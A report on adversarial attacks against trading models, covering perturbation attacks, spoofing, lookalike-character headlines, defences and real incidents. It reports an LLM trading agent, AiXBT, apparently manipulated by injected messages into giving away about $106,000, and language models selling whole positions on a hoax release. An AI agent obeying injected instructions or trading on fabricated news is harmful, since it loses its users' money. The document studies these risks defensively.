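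| Training | Accuracy, 88 stocks | Accuracy, 50 stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.90% | 51.94% |
| With random changes | 55.08% | 52.43% |
| With adversarial changes | 57.20% | 53.05% |

The gain on the 88 stocks is useful if it's real, but the test covers only three months, and shares tend to rise and fall together. The gain on the 50 stocks comes from a full year but is only about one percentage point.

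Feng and colleagues did not alter the prices. They changed the list of numbers *e* that the network computes just before its answer, partly because gradients for the whole price history take longer to calculate. The answer is *ŷ* = *w* · *e* + *b*, where a positive value means "up" and a negative one "down". If the correct answer *y* is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, the worst change of length *ε* gives

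$$y\,\hat y_{\text{adv}}=y\,\hat y-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$$

The network's confidence in the correct answer therefore falls by the same amount for every example. Training against this change forces the network to be right by a wider margin, but it doesn't involve identifying which price changes an attacker could use.

In a test with changes of this kind, the ordinary network's accuracy fell 4.31 times as much as that of the adversarially trained one. This is weak evidence of protection against altered prices, because outsiders cannot reach the numbers inside the network, and a network can resist a change of fixed size just by making those numbers larger. The adversarially trained network's outputs did spread out, with their range widening from roughly (−0.2, 0.3) to (−0.6, 0.6).

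The two results are compatible because the networks overfit to different degrees. In Feng and colleagues' ordinary network, the loss kept falling on the training data but not on new data, which suggests that the network was learning chance patterns. Requiring a wider margin can discourage that. Nehemya and colleagues' networks were right about 67% of the time on both training and new data, so they had little overfitting to correct.

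The two teams also chose the strength of the training differently. Feng and colleagues set the size of the changes, and their weight in the loss, based on how accurately the network forecast separate, unaltered data, so they would have chosen weak changes if strong ones had hurt accuracy. Nehemya and colleagues kept adding perturbed data to see how much protection they could get. Attacking the price inputs to Feng and colleagues' network would show whether its gain in accuracy comes with any protection.

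### Detectors and second brokers

A trader could instead leave the model unchanged and try to filter out altered prices. Nehemya and colleagues built two detectors, one that compares each price window with the most similar known examples and one that uses a neural network. They trained both on data in which 10% of the windows contained the perturbation, then tested them on later weeks with the same proportion of altered windows. The first detector missed the altered windows. The second found more of them but raised many false alarms, and both got worse as the weeks passed.

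The defender in these tests knew the exact perturbation and how often it occurred, which Nehemya and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. False alarms would matter more in practice. Suppose a detector catches 80% of altered windows and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. Almost half of its alarms are correct if one window in ten is altered, but fewer than 1% are if one in 1,000 is. A trader who sits out every flagged window would then lose about a tenth of all trading opportunities to guard against a rare event. A complex detector also takes time to run, which a high-frequency trader may not have.

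Traders could also buy the same data from several brokers and discard prices that don't match. Nehemya and colleagues object that this is expensive for an individual, and that feeds differ even without an attack because of errors and timing. Timing is a serious problem because the perturbation is so small. A share with an annual volatility of 20% typically moves by 0.02% in about six seconds, so one-minute prices from two brokers recorded six seconds apart would often differ by as much as the attack changes a price.

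Comparing feeds should work better after the event. Timing differences go in both directions and tend to cancel out over hundreds of windows, whereas a fixed perturbation leaves the same pattern every time. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that regulators could do this analysis offline, since they don't have to react within milliseconds. An attacker could respond by varying the pattern. Comparing feeds also doesn't protect against decoy orders, which are real orders and appear in every broker's feed.

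### Hedging when the market differs from the training data

Adversarial training has had more success in hedging, where the aim is to limit losses. A bank that sells a call option on a share gives the buyer the right to buy that share at a fixed price, say $100, on a later date. If the share is then worth $110, the bank owes $10. To offset this risk, it holds some of the shares and adjusts the number as the price moves. In deep hedging, a neural network chooses the number. The bank's result is

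$$\text{profit}=p_0+\sum_t h_t\,(S_{t+1}-S_t)-\text{payoff}$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the price the buyer paid for the option, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the number of shares held at time *t* and *S<sub>t</sub>* is the share price. The network usually learns from thousands of simulated price paths, and the real market may not resemble them.

He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, attack the whole collection of paths at once. An ordinary attack may change each path by up to *ε*. Theirs limits a kind of average change instead:

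$$\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} d_n^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\varepsilon$$

Here *d<sub>n</sub>* is the largest change to the price at any point on path *n*. With 100 paths, *p* = 2 and *ε* = 0.1, the attacker could move every path by 0.1, or move four paths by 0.5 and leave the other 96 unchanged. The limit defines a set of probability distributions close to the original one, called a Wasserstein ball.

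To spend this budget well, the attack calculates the gradient *g<sub>n</sub>* of the hedging loss for each path. When *p* = 2, its basic step is

$$\hat S_n=S_n+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g_n)\,\frac{\lVert g_n\rVert_1}{\Upsilon}$$

where ‖*g<sub>n</sub>*‖<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and *Υ* is the root mean square of those sums over all the paths. A path twice as sensitive as another therefore moves twice as far. Stronger versions of the attack repeat smaller steps and shrink the changes whenever they exceed the budget.

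He and colleagues tried this on a network trained in a simulated market with changing volatility. The attacks raised the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes from 1.93 to 2.45 at *ε* = 0.1 and to 8.07 at *ε* = 0.5. They then trained new networks on original and attacked paths and tested them on a million new, unattacked ones. With 5,000 training paths, adversarial training cut the average loss from 6.21 to 2.86. With 100,000, networks trained with and without it lost about 1.95. In this test, adversarial training mainly made up for a shortage of data and didn't worsen performance on ordinary paths.

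He and colleagues also tested the networks on real share prices from 9 March 2020, during the Covid crash. Adversarial training improved the result for all five companies when the training simulations used a single set of market parameters. For Microsoft, it cut the loss from 4.34 to 0.56, with the share price scaled to start at 10. When the simulations already allowed for uncertain parameters, it improved the result for only three of the five. All the tests start on the same day, so they are closer to one test of a crash than to five independent ones. They also measure robustness to a changed market rather than to an attack, although He and colleagues report that the adversarially trained strategies lose less under their attack too. They acknowledge that performance is sensitive to the choice of *ε*.

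A market that keeps drifting is harder to prepare for, because older data become less relevant. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, give the simulated adversary a second power. It can alter the paths, as before, and can also make the paths on which the network does badly count for more. For small changes, and with one common measure of how far the weights have moved, the worst-case loss is approximately

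$$\bar L+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon+\sigma\sqrt{2\tau}$$

where *L̄* is the average loss, *σ* is the spread of losses between paths and *τ* limits the change in weights. The adversary therefore penalises a network that is sensitive to small price changes, and one that does well on most paths but very badly on a few.

The researchers simulated eight successive periods in which the share's average growth and volatility gradually changed. They trained on the first five, used the sixth to choose the budgets and tested on the last two. The table gives the loss in the final period, again averaged over the worst outcomes.

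| Training | Loss in final period |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.99 |
| Adversary changes the weights | 8.13 |
| Adversary alters the paths | 7.81 |
| Both | 7.27 |
| Both, with recent paths counting for more | 7.22 |

Using both powers cut the loss by 19%, while average profit fell by only 0.04, less than the usual variation between training runs. Giving recent paths more weight hardly reduced the loss further, but it cut trading by over a quarter, which would save money in a market with fees.

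The results were weaker in simulations based on the real prices of five companies. Schneider and colleagues fitted separate models to prices from 2008–2019, 2020–2023 and 2024–2025, which they used for training, validation and testing respectively. With two training methods for each company, adversarial training lowered the risk in six of ten comparisons and left it the same in three. Prices fell less severely in the test period than in the earlier ones, so networks trained for worst-case conditions had less chance to benefit. The whole study tested robustness to changes in the market, not to deliberate attacks.

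### An adversary that controls the economy

*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* applies a similar idea to an agent that trades for profit. A neural network generates artificial price histories to match 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. During training, an adversary shifts these indicators to hurt the agent. The agent can't observe the shift, so it must form a belief about current conditions from recent prices. The researchers justify this set-up by noting that published economic data lag behind the economy.

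They tested the agent on nine exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares), using real prices from 2021 to 2024. Its annual return averaged 16.5%, compared with 12.0% when random shifts replaced the adversary's and 9.7% for a standard reinforcement-learning agent. On every fund, the full method also had smaller falls from its peak than the version with random shifts. For one currency fund, all three figures for the random version are identical to those for an unrelated method, so one set is probably a copying error. Leaving that fund out barely changes the gap between the full method and the random version.

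In one of the comparison methods, the adversary disturbs the agent's observations directly, which is closer to an attack on the data feed. This method's average return was 8.9%, compared with 10.4% for the agent it was based on. On the gold fund, the annual return fell from 9.3% to 1.4%, while the largest fall from a peak shrank from 11.1% to 2.8%. The researchers describe the resulting agent as too conservative. Preparing for altered observations may therefore reduce returns more than preparing for a different economy, although the effect varied widely between funds.

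The full method took about 22 hours of training per fund and needs less than three milliseconds for each daily decision, so computing time is a minor burden. The agent was tested on the market of 2021–2024, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond to false prices.

### Two pictures of the same prices

Some models turn recent prices into an image and classify it as they would a photograph. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) tests whether a second image makes such a model harder to fool. One image is a chart of 15 days of prices and trading volumes for gold in Shanghai, and the other is a grid of 15 technical indicators. Some networks stack the two images at the start, while others process them separately and combine the results at the end.

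The attacker in this test had full knowledge of the network and could change every pixel slightly. The scores below are Matthews correlations, which are 1 if every forecast is right, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every forecast is wrong. The column headings give the largest change allowed per pixel.

| Network | Images altered | No attack | 0.25/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, stacked images | Both | 0.089 | −0.014 | −0.317 |
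| Small, separate images | Indicators | 0.121 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| Small, separate images | Price chart | 0.121 | 0.081 | −0.029 |
| Small, separate images | Both | 0.121 | 0.071 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, separate images | Both | 0.095 | −0.983 | −1.000 |

Processing the images separately helped the small network, especially when the attacker altered only the indicators. It did little for ResNet-18, a larger network first trained on ordinary photographs, which got almost every forecast wrong after the smallest change.

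The second image is not fully independent of the first, because both come from the same prices. An intruder who altered the price feed would change both at once, but couldn't set each pixel freely. Ma describes the test as a measure of worst-case sensitivity, not a realistic attack. The smallest change in the test is a quarter of one brightness step. An ordinary image file stores only whole steps, so saving the chart before the network reads it would erase that change, but a change of 1/255, which is one full step, would survive.

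These models had little predictive skill to protect from attacks. The scores cover only days on which the price then moved by at least 0.6%, and a trader can't identify those days in advance. When all days were included, the models did no better than guessing.

### Cleaning the headlines

Some defences against attacks on text require less computation. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that replaces the Cyrillic lookalikes in a headline with the Latin letters they imitate. It defeated their lookalike attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Its success was almost guaranteed, because the program reverses the list of substitutions the attack uses.

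Attackers could also use other lookalike characters, such as a vertical bar in place of the "l" in "Google" ("Goog|e"). A program that turned every bar into an "l" would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators. Holding back any English headline that contains a non-Latin letter would catch more lookalikes but would still miss the vertical bar. Similarly, a filter that removes text marked as invisible might miss text with a font size of zero, or text in almost the same colour as the background.

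Traders could also choose a more robust language model, but Rizvani and colleagues warn that this may reduce profits. In their simulations, O3 earned 2.7 points less than FinLLaMA without an attack, but one day of lookalike letters changed O3's return by an average of 3.4 points less than FinLLaMA's. If these figures are accurate and every change is a loss, O3 is the better choice only if the chance of an attack during the 14 months is above about 80%. But the 2.7-point gap comes from single runs, so the true gap could be much smaller, or zero.

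The attack is hard to detect afterwards because the system still makes money and the owner cannot see that it would have made more. The owner could also easily blame lower profits on an unpredictable market. Rizvani and colleagues therefore recommend that news suppliers record where and when they obtained each headline, and keep both the page's raw code and an image of what a reader would have seen so that an investigator could compare them. They also suggest combining text cleaning with a language model that can raise an alarm or block a trade when a headline looks suspicious.

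### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can plan around it. For example, the attacker can search for a perturbation that changes the forecast but keeps a detector's score below the alarm level. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Nehemya and colleagues cite this work but did not let their own attacker adapt to the detectors or the retrained networks. Rizvani and colleagues did not test their text cleaner against an attacker who knew which characters it replaced.

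Some of the other experiments did use an informed attacker, in the narrow sense that the attacks by Ma, by Feng and colleagues, and by He and colleagues use the gradients of the networks they target. Ma's attack follows the gradients of the complete network, including the part that combines the two images. But these attackers change pixels, numbers inside the network, or thousands of price paths at once, and a spoofer or an intruder on a data feed could do none of these.

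A more useful test would limit the attacker to realistic means, such as orders placed on a limited budget or small changes to live prices, and let them design a new attack each time the defence improves. It should also report the system's profit after costs when it isn't under attack, because a model can become robust by hardly trading. Meanwhile, a firm can use protections that don't require a robust model, such as the halts and loss limits described earlier, or a suitably arranged group of agents.

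## Are neural networks trading live, and has anyone attacked one?

Neural networks trade live. Some trading firms base their orders on machine-learned forecasts, and since 2026 ordinary investors have been able to let a large language model trade for them. There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone misleading one of these networks with an input computed to do so. Several frauds and attacks come close, and one think tank has described an episode that might qualify, but it gave no evidence that outsiders can check.

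### Agents at banks and funds

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator. According to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, and 105 of them answered the full questionnaire. Among those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

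Trading is one of the tasks that firms are slowest to hand over to AI agents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that under 10% of firms expect agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned uses. The survey's percentages count every firm equally, but the ten largest respondents run 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly important to their business. How much two firms with autonomous agents matter therefore depends on their size.

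Evidence from elsewhere is similar but vaguer. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in 2026 that trading firms use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In Hong Kong, the securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查* reports that 30% used AI agents and another 25% were running pilots. The uses included "some trading-related activities", which could range from drafting a note for a trader to sending an order.

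In a 2025 survey by the Alternative Investment Management Association, a trade body, 58% of investment managers expected to use AI more in their investment process, up from 20% two years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street’s AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading*. The survey measured what managers expected to do, and the 58% would include any who planned only to have a chatbot summarise company reports.

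### Forecasts without agents

None of these surveys measures how many neural networks influence live orders. The UK figures on autonomy concern agents, which plan and carry out tasks. A price-prediction model like those Goldblum and colleagues attacked isn't an agent, so a firm could run many of them and still truthfully report that it has no autonomous AI agents. The usual estimates of how much trading is algorithmic include programs that follow fixed rules, so they don't show how much trading uses neural networks.

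Trading firms' own statements are more useful here, although they are also advertising. XTX Markets, a London firm that trades its own money, says it uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 instruments and trades on the forecasts. It also says it owns more than 25,000 GPUs, the chips used to train large neural networks. Machine learning includes simpler methods, but it would be very surprising if a firm with that much hardware used no neural networks in its trading.

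A firm can truthfully say that AI doesn't make its trading decisions even if a model plays a large role in them. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide trades by itself, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Yet Bridgewater opened a fund in 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning for its investment decisions, under human supervision. The protection that supervision gives depends on what the supervisor can see. Somebody who approves a list of trades each morning might catch an absurd one, but would have little chance of noticing that a price input was wrong by 0.02%.

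Neural networks almost certainly influence a substantial amount of professional trading, but nobody outside the trading firms can say how much, or which designs and inputs the firms use.

### 150,000 accounts at one broker

Retail trading is easier to assess because brokers advertise it. In May 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting technically minded customers connect their own AI agents to its platform. In late September it offered built-in agents to all its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the customer chose among models from OpenAI and Anthropic and gave the agent instructions in plain English. These models are neural networks that can place real orders.

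By then, customers had opened more than 150,000 accounts for agents, about one for every 200 customers. The number of accounts that trade is unknown. Roberts writes that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but TradingPedia's *Robinhood Rallies on AI Agents and 24/7 Trading Shift* (2026) describes the same figure as tool queries. Tool queries are much more plausible, because 30 million trades a day would average about 200 per account, including the idle ones. An agent watching a few shares could easily look up 200 prices a day.

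The model's control over the order also varies. If a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the customer has made the decision and the model only places the order. A customer can also have the agent check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions are met, or search for opportunities overnight. An agent searching for opportunities may choose which stock to trade, when and how much, and false news could change all three choices. Robinhood gives each agent a separate account and lets the customer cap the size of its trades or approve every order, which limits losses if the customer uses these settings.

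Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let customers connect their own agents, and Wang and Saxena add Interactive Brokers. In their study of simulated crashes, Wang and Saxena also list RockAlpha and Composer as services whose agents already manage real money.

### Six real cases

An incident counts as an attack by adversarial perturbation on a live neural-network trading system only if it meets three conditions: an automated trader was misled, that trader used a neural network, and somebody computed the input to mislead it. The table applies these conditions to six well-documented or widely reported incidents.

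| Case | Automated trader misled? | Neural network? | Input computed to mislead it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | Perhaps, along with many people | No sign of one | No |
| Norwegian day traders, 2007–2008 | Yes | Apparently not | Worked out by hand |
| Coscia's spoofing, 2011 | Very probably | Not established | No, fixed rules |
| Associated Press hack, 2013 | Probably | Not established | No |
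| Two Sigma's models, 2021–2023 | No, an insider changed the models | Not disclosed | No |
| AiXBT's wallet, 2025 | Accounts differ | Yes | No |

### Two hoaxes

On 25 August 2000, a former employee of a news-release service sent out a false announcement about Emulex, a maker of computer-networking equipment. It reported that the chief executive had resigned, that the company would restate its earnings and that the US securities regulator, the SEC, was investigating. Emulex lost $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes. The hoaxer, who later went to prison, had been losing money on a bet that the shares would fall. He ended the day about $241,000 ahead, according to the SEC.

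Stop-loss orders probably deepened the fall, but they respond to the price, not the news. People who read the announcement believed it because news organisations repeated it. A similar hoax could now mislead a neural network directly. When Wang and Saxena gave the Emulex release to three language models in 2026, all three sold their entire position. Such a hoax would still meet only two of the three conditions, because the hoaxer would be writing an ordinary lie without computing anything.

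The false tweet about explosions at the White House is the more interesting of the two hoaxes because news-reading software was already trading in April 2013. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press account and posted the tweet. Wang and Saxena cite an estimate that the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost $136 billion in value within three minutes. The index recovered within minutes once the agency said it had been hacked.

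The speed makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that news-reading programs sold in response to the tweet. Traders and programs that never saw the tweet could have sold because the price was falling. Many systems of that period looked for keywords such as "explosion", which doesn't require a neural network. The hackers supported the Syrian government and were seeking attention, and there is no public evidence that they traded on the hoax.

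### Two ways to exploit an algorithm

The Norwegian case used the method closest to those in the research literature, though its target was much simpler than a neural network. Two day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, noticed that a program run by Timber Hill, a market maker owned by Interactive Brokers, moved its prices in thinly traded shares by the same amount after a trade of any size.

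An example with invented numbers shows how a trader could exploit this. The program buys at 10.00 kroner and sells at 10.10, and raises both prices by 0.05 after each sale it makes. A trader buys 10,000 shares at 10.10, then only 40 more in four purchases of ten. The five purchases raise the program's buying price to 10.25, and selling everything back at that price earns the trader about 1,500 kroner.

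The traders had worked out the rule by watching how the program responded, which researchers would call a black-box attack. A market maker is unusually open to such attacks because it displays prices continuously and every small trade is a query. A neural network that set a market maker's prices would be exposed in the same way, although an attacker would need many more queries to learn its behaviour, and each would cost a little money.

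An Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation in 2010, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Unlike a spoofer's orders, theirs were real and led to real trades. So at least in Norway, a trader who finds a predictable mistake in an algorithm and trades on it openly may not be committing a crime.

In 2011 Michael Coscia, a futures trader in New Jersey, hired a programmer to write software that placed a small order on one side of the market and large ones on the other. The software cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, or as soon as the small order filled or any of the large ones began to trade. It then repeated the process with the sides swapped. Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months. A Chicago jury convicted him of fraud and spoofing in 2015, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2017.

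The appeals court's opinion reports how often Coscia's orders traded, which is data that simulations rarely have. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, but only 0.08% of the large ones, which were the bait, did. The invented profit example in the section on market reactions assumed that the bait would trade 1% of the time. At Coscia's rate, the expected loss on that bait falls from 18 cents to under two. With fast enough software, then, bait can cost very little, not counting legal penalties.

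High-frequency trading firms were among those on the other side of the trades, so the program very probably misled some algorithms. Whether any of them used a neural network was irrelevant to the trial, because prosecutors had to prove that Coscia meant to cancel the orders. The same is true of spoofing cases in general, so firms using neural networks may already have lost money to spoofers many times without any court or regulator having a reason to record it. Even if one of Coscia's victims did use a neural network, his software wouldn't meet the third condition, because it followed fixed rules and wasn't fitted to any particular victim.

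### Tampering from the inside

Two Sigma, a large New York hedge fund group, trades on the forecasts of computer models. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle SEC charges, after repaying $165 million to funds that had lost money. According to the SEC, employees had pointed out by March 2019 that staff could change the models' parameters without proper controls, but the firm didn't deal with the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one researcher made unauthorised changes to 14 models. US authorities charged the former researcher with fraud in September 2025, alleging that the changes made the models look more original than they were and so increased the researcher's pay.

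Someone rewrote part of these models, which is the fourth route described in the first section and the one least like an adversarial perturbation. The SEC did not disclose whether the models were neural networks. The case is still informative about detection, because the changes went uncorrected for almost two years at a firm with exceptional expertise in this kind of model, and they affected investments by hundreds of millions of dollars.

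The remaining case involves a much smaller sum and AiXBT, a language-model agent that comments on cryptocurrencies online and had control of a digital wallet. In March 2025 it sent about 55.5 ether, then worth some $106,000, to a stranger. PointGuard AI's *AI Trading Bot Manipulated Into Six-Figure Loss* attributes the loss to messages that the agent mistook for legitimate instructions, and rules out a break-in. The agent's operator, however, said at the time that an intruder had got into its control panel and queued the messages there. Neither source is neutral, because PointGuard AI sells security for AI systems and the operator had reasons to defend the agent's judgement.

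If PointGuard AI is right, this was a successful prompt injection against a neural network that controlled real money, and the closest thing to a confirmed case of an attack on a live trading model. The operator's account is that someone broke in and stole the money. Even on PointGuard AI's account, the attacker used instructions in ordinary language and got the agent to give money away, not to make a bad trade.

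### The March 2025 claim

*Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, from the US foreign-policy think tank Atlantic Council, claims that multiple Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025, "suggesting" that poisoning attacks had subtly altered data and market signals and distorted their models' predictions. If the claim is true and the models were neural networks, this would be the first known attack of the kind that the experiments simulate, and it would have affected several institutions at once.

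The article names no institution, market, supplier or source, and describes the details as confidential. Web searches turn up no independent report of the episode. This is only modest evidence that the episode didn't happen, because searches can miss paywalled reports and news archives, and a confidential incident would leave no public report.

However, the institutions reportedly observed unusual trading, and the attack is an inference from it. The article's next sentence treats that inference as established and presents the episode as proof that financial warfare now includes attacks on models. The article then mentions universal perturbations that can fool trading models, but nothing connects this laboratory result to the events of March 2025. It also uses the term "poisoning" loosely, because it seems to describe false inputs to models already in use, which is evasion.

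A more obvious cause of unusual trading that month was investors' reaction to new tariffs, which took US shares more than 10% below their February peak. Models trained on calmer markets would have made unusual errors, and several institutions would have noticed them at about the same time. To attack several institutions, someone would have had to corrupt data from a supplier they all used or place deceptive orders in a market where they all traded.

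The institutions could distinguish these explanations fairly easily by comparing the prices their systems received with the exchange's own record, a check similar to the offline one that Nehemya and colleagues suggest for regulators. If the prices matched, nobody had altered the feed, and the remaining question would be who had placed which orders. A regulator could publish the result without naming anyone. Until someone does, there is too little evidence to count the claim as a known attack or to call it disproved.

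### Could a firm tell that it had been attacked?

A slow trading system could lose half its profit to an attacker without its owner being able to tell. Suppose the result of each trade, or each day, typically varies by *s* around its average, and an attack lowers the average by *d*. The number of results needed before the drop is twice the standard error is

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

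Take a fund that earns 0.05% a day on average, with daily results that vary by 1%. An attack that halves the profit lowers the average by 0.025%. The owner would need 6,400 trading days, or about 25 years, to distinguish that from bad luck. A high-frequency firm is in a much better position. If it earns an average of 0.1 cents a share on each trade, and the results vary by one cent, a halving of its profit would show up after 1,600 trades, which might take less than a day. (Both calculations assume that the results are independent and that the owner knows the true average before the attack, so the real numbers would be higher.)

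Even a firm that notices a drop in performance may attribute it to the normal decline in forecast accuracy over time. The Straits Times describes a model by Shuchen Meng and Xupeng Chen of New York University in which a profitable trading signal loses half its excess return in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI became widespread. If that is even roughly right, trading models commonly stop making money over time without being attacked.

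Some firms also know little about the AI systems they use. In the UK survey, 53% of the most important systems came from outside suppliers, and 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of firms claimed to understand supplied systems in depth. For the important ones, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. These figures cover all kinds of AI in finance, and a specialist trading firm probably knows its own models far better. They are more relevant to a bank or fund manager that buys forecasts from a supplier.

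The Atlantic Council article suggests looking for attackers with "canary orders" designed to provoke a telltale response. A firm might learn something from this, but it would be spoofing if it intended to cancel the orders before they traded.

### How much does the lack of a case prove?

How much the absence of a known case tells us depends on how likely an attack would be to become public. If each successful attack had a 2% chance of becoming known, fifty attacks would all stay hidden about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). If the chance were 50%, five attacks would all stay hidden only about 3% of the time. Regulators and journalists would have investigated a conspicuous crash, so the absence of a known case is good evidence that nobody has caused one with a computed perturbation, but it is poor evidence about attacks that cost a firm a few thousand dollars a day.

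Trading firms do have determined attackers. Hedgeweek, citing Bloomberg, reports that intruders targeted Point72, Millennium, Citadel and Two Sigma, mainly through deceptive phone calls. Two Sigma confirmed that it had blocked an attempt, and Point72 told its investors about one, but anonymous sources named the targets, and three of the four firms declined to comment publicly. The intruders were trying to get into internal systems, and nothing in the report suggests that they wanted to mislead a model. The case does show that the public can learn of an attack on a secretive firm, though partly by luck.

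The lack of a known attack on language models is even less reassuring, because there has been so little time for one. Some Robinhood customers have had agents since May 2026, but most could not get one until the end of September. An attacker using a false headline may also have had few agents to target in any one share. Professional price-prediction networks have been exposed for much longer, so the lack of a known attack on them is somewhat more reassuring, even allowing for secrecy.

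Better evidence may come from the UK, where the FCA has confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will cover significant AI failures and near-misses, according to The Legal 500. Firms can report only what they notice, so these reports would reveal crude attacks sooner than subtle ones.

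## Why have deployed trading models had so little adversarial testing?

Nobody has established the reason. Firms keep their trading models secret, and some of the data are expensive or restricted, so outsiders attack substitute models instead. Firms can still attack their own models, and some may do so in private, but they have little legal incentive. The main US and EU rules on trading software require checks on order limits, capacity and computer security, but none specifically requires a firm to test its forecasts against inputs chosen by an adversary.

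### Secret models

Researchers have documented secrecy as an obstacle. Rizvani and colleagues know of no open-source trading system that real companies use and researchers can test, and they note that firms don't publish how their systems process news. Researchers have still learned a good deal about forecasts from experiments on order books and price feeds that used no trading system, so Apruzzese and Rizvani go too far when they call a meaningful security assessment impossible without a system good enough to deploy. But they are right about financial losses, which depend on the trading rule as well as the forecast.

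The industry has contributed to public research despite its secrecy. JPMorgan Chase supported the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues, and its researchers showed how one-share orders can disrupt forecasts. One of Faghan's co-authors worked at the Royal Bank of Canada, and an unnamed company let academics attack its trading software in a simulated market. Firms also discuss their methods in general terms. *All Episodes*, the archive of the trading firm Jane Street's podcast Signals and Threads, includes a 2025 interview with In Young Cho, who helps lead the firm's machine-learning research. Cho discusses the shift from simple linear models to deep neural networks.

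Apart from the unnamed company, these firms contributed money, staff or general remarks, but none gave researchers access to a model it trades with. Secrecy therefore explains which models researchers attack better than it explains whether firms take part in the research.

A prototype is easier to examine than a deployed model. *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm* (Patel, 2021) describes how the security company F-Secure studied FLEXIMAREX, a planned market in which households, factories and energy companies would trade promises to use more or less electricity at a set time. Software agents trained by reinforcement learning would place the orders. Samuel Marchal of F-Secure listed five goals an attacker might have: moving energy prices for profit, disabling one participant's agent for ransom, damaging an energy company, causing a blackout, and copying a trading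 algorithm without paying for it.

An attacker could mislead one agent by altering the data from the device that reports how much energy its owner produces, uses and stores, but tampering with the marketplace's own data might be more effective for misleading many agents. An attacker could also corrupt the public software libraries or simulated markets that developers use for training. Marchal did not carry out any attacks, so the analysis has no success rates. FLEXIMAREX also had public support from Business Finland and no established profits to protect, whereas a firm whose income depends on its forecasts has more reason for secrecy.

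Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the newer agents built on language models. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two systems from one laboratory. In the first, 3,505 agents traded their users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The second ran from June to August, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices. Anyone can download the first system's model, Qwen3-235B, so an outsider could attack the same network, although they would also need the instructions and market data it received.

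The researchers studied how users' settings, the wording of the instructions and the display of market data affected the agents' behaviour. A researcher could also use records like these for an adversarial test: take a decision the agent made, change one item in the agent's input, and run the model again.

### Data that researchers can't pass on

Rizvani and colleagues used a paid archive of headlines from the data company Refinitiv. They cannot release it, even though every headline refers to news that was already public, so another team would have to buy access to repeat the experiment exactly. Professionals use this kind of data too. In a survey by the same researchers, 16 of 27 practitioners said that data suppliers prepare the news for analysis or trading models.

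Restricted data can explain only part of the shortage, however. Rizvani and colleagues took their daily share prices from Yahoo Finance, and academics can get historical order books from LOBSTER. Researchers could have used these two sources to test price-prediction models far more than they have, and trading firms already own or rent the data.

### Would a live test be illegal?

A researcher who used the first section's decoy order to test a live trading system would intend to cancel it. In US futures markets, that intention makes the order spoofing, which is illegal even when done for research. Under the CFTC's 2013 interpretation, a single instance can be a violation. For shares, US authorities rely on broader bans on manipulation and fraud.

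The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is wider. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It also covers spreading false information when the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. A researcher who posted a made-up report of an arrest to see whether LLM agents would sell could therefore break it too.

Even if the targeted model's owner consented to the test, decoy orders would still be unlawful, because everyone else in the market would see them too.

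Many useful tests don't need a live market. A firm can add decoys to recorded order books or change the prices in a copy of its data feed. It could also feed false news to an agent trading with a simulated account, without the news reaching anyone else. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), usually known as RTS 6, requires firms to do much of their testing in an environment separate from their live systems. Firms can build this environment themselves or use one from an exchange or a supplier.

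The ban is documented, and it plausibly deters outsiders from experimenting on live order books. It doesn't explain why a firm would leave its own model untested offline. But it does hinder measuring how real traders respond to a decoy, which no simulation can establish.

### Who gains from publishing a weakness?

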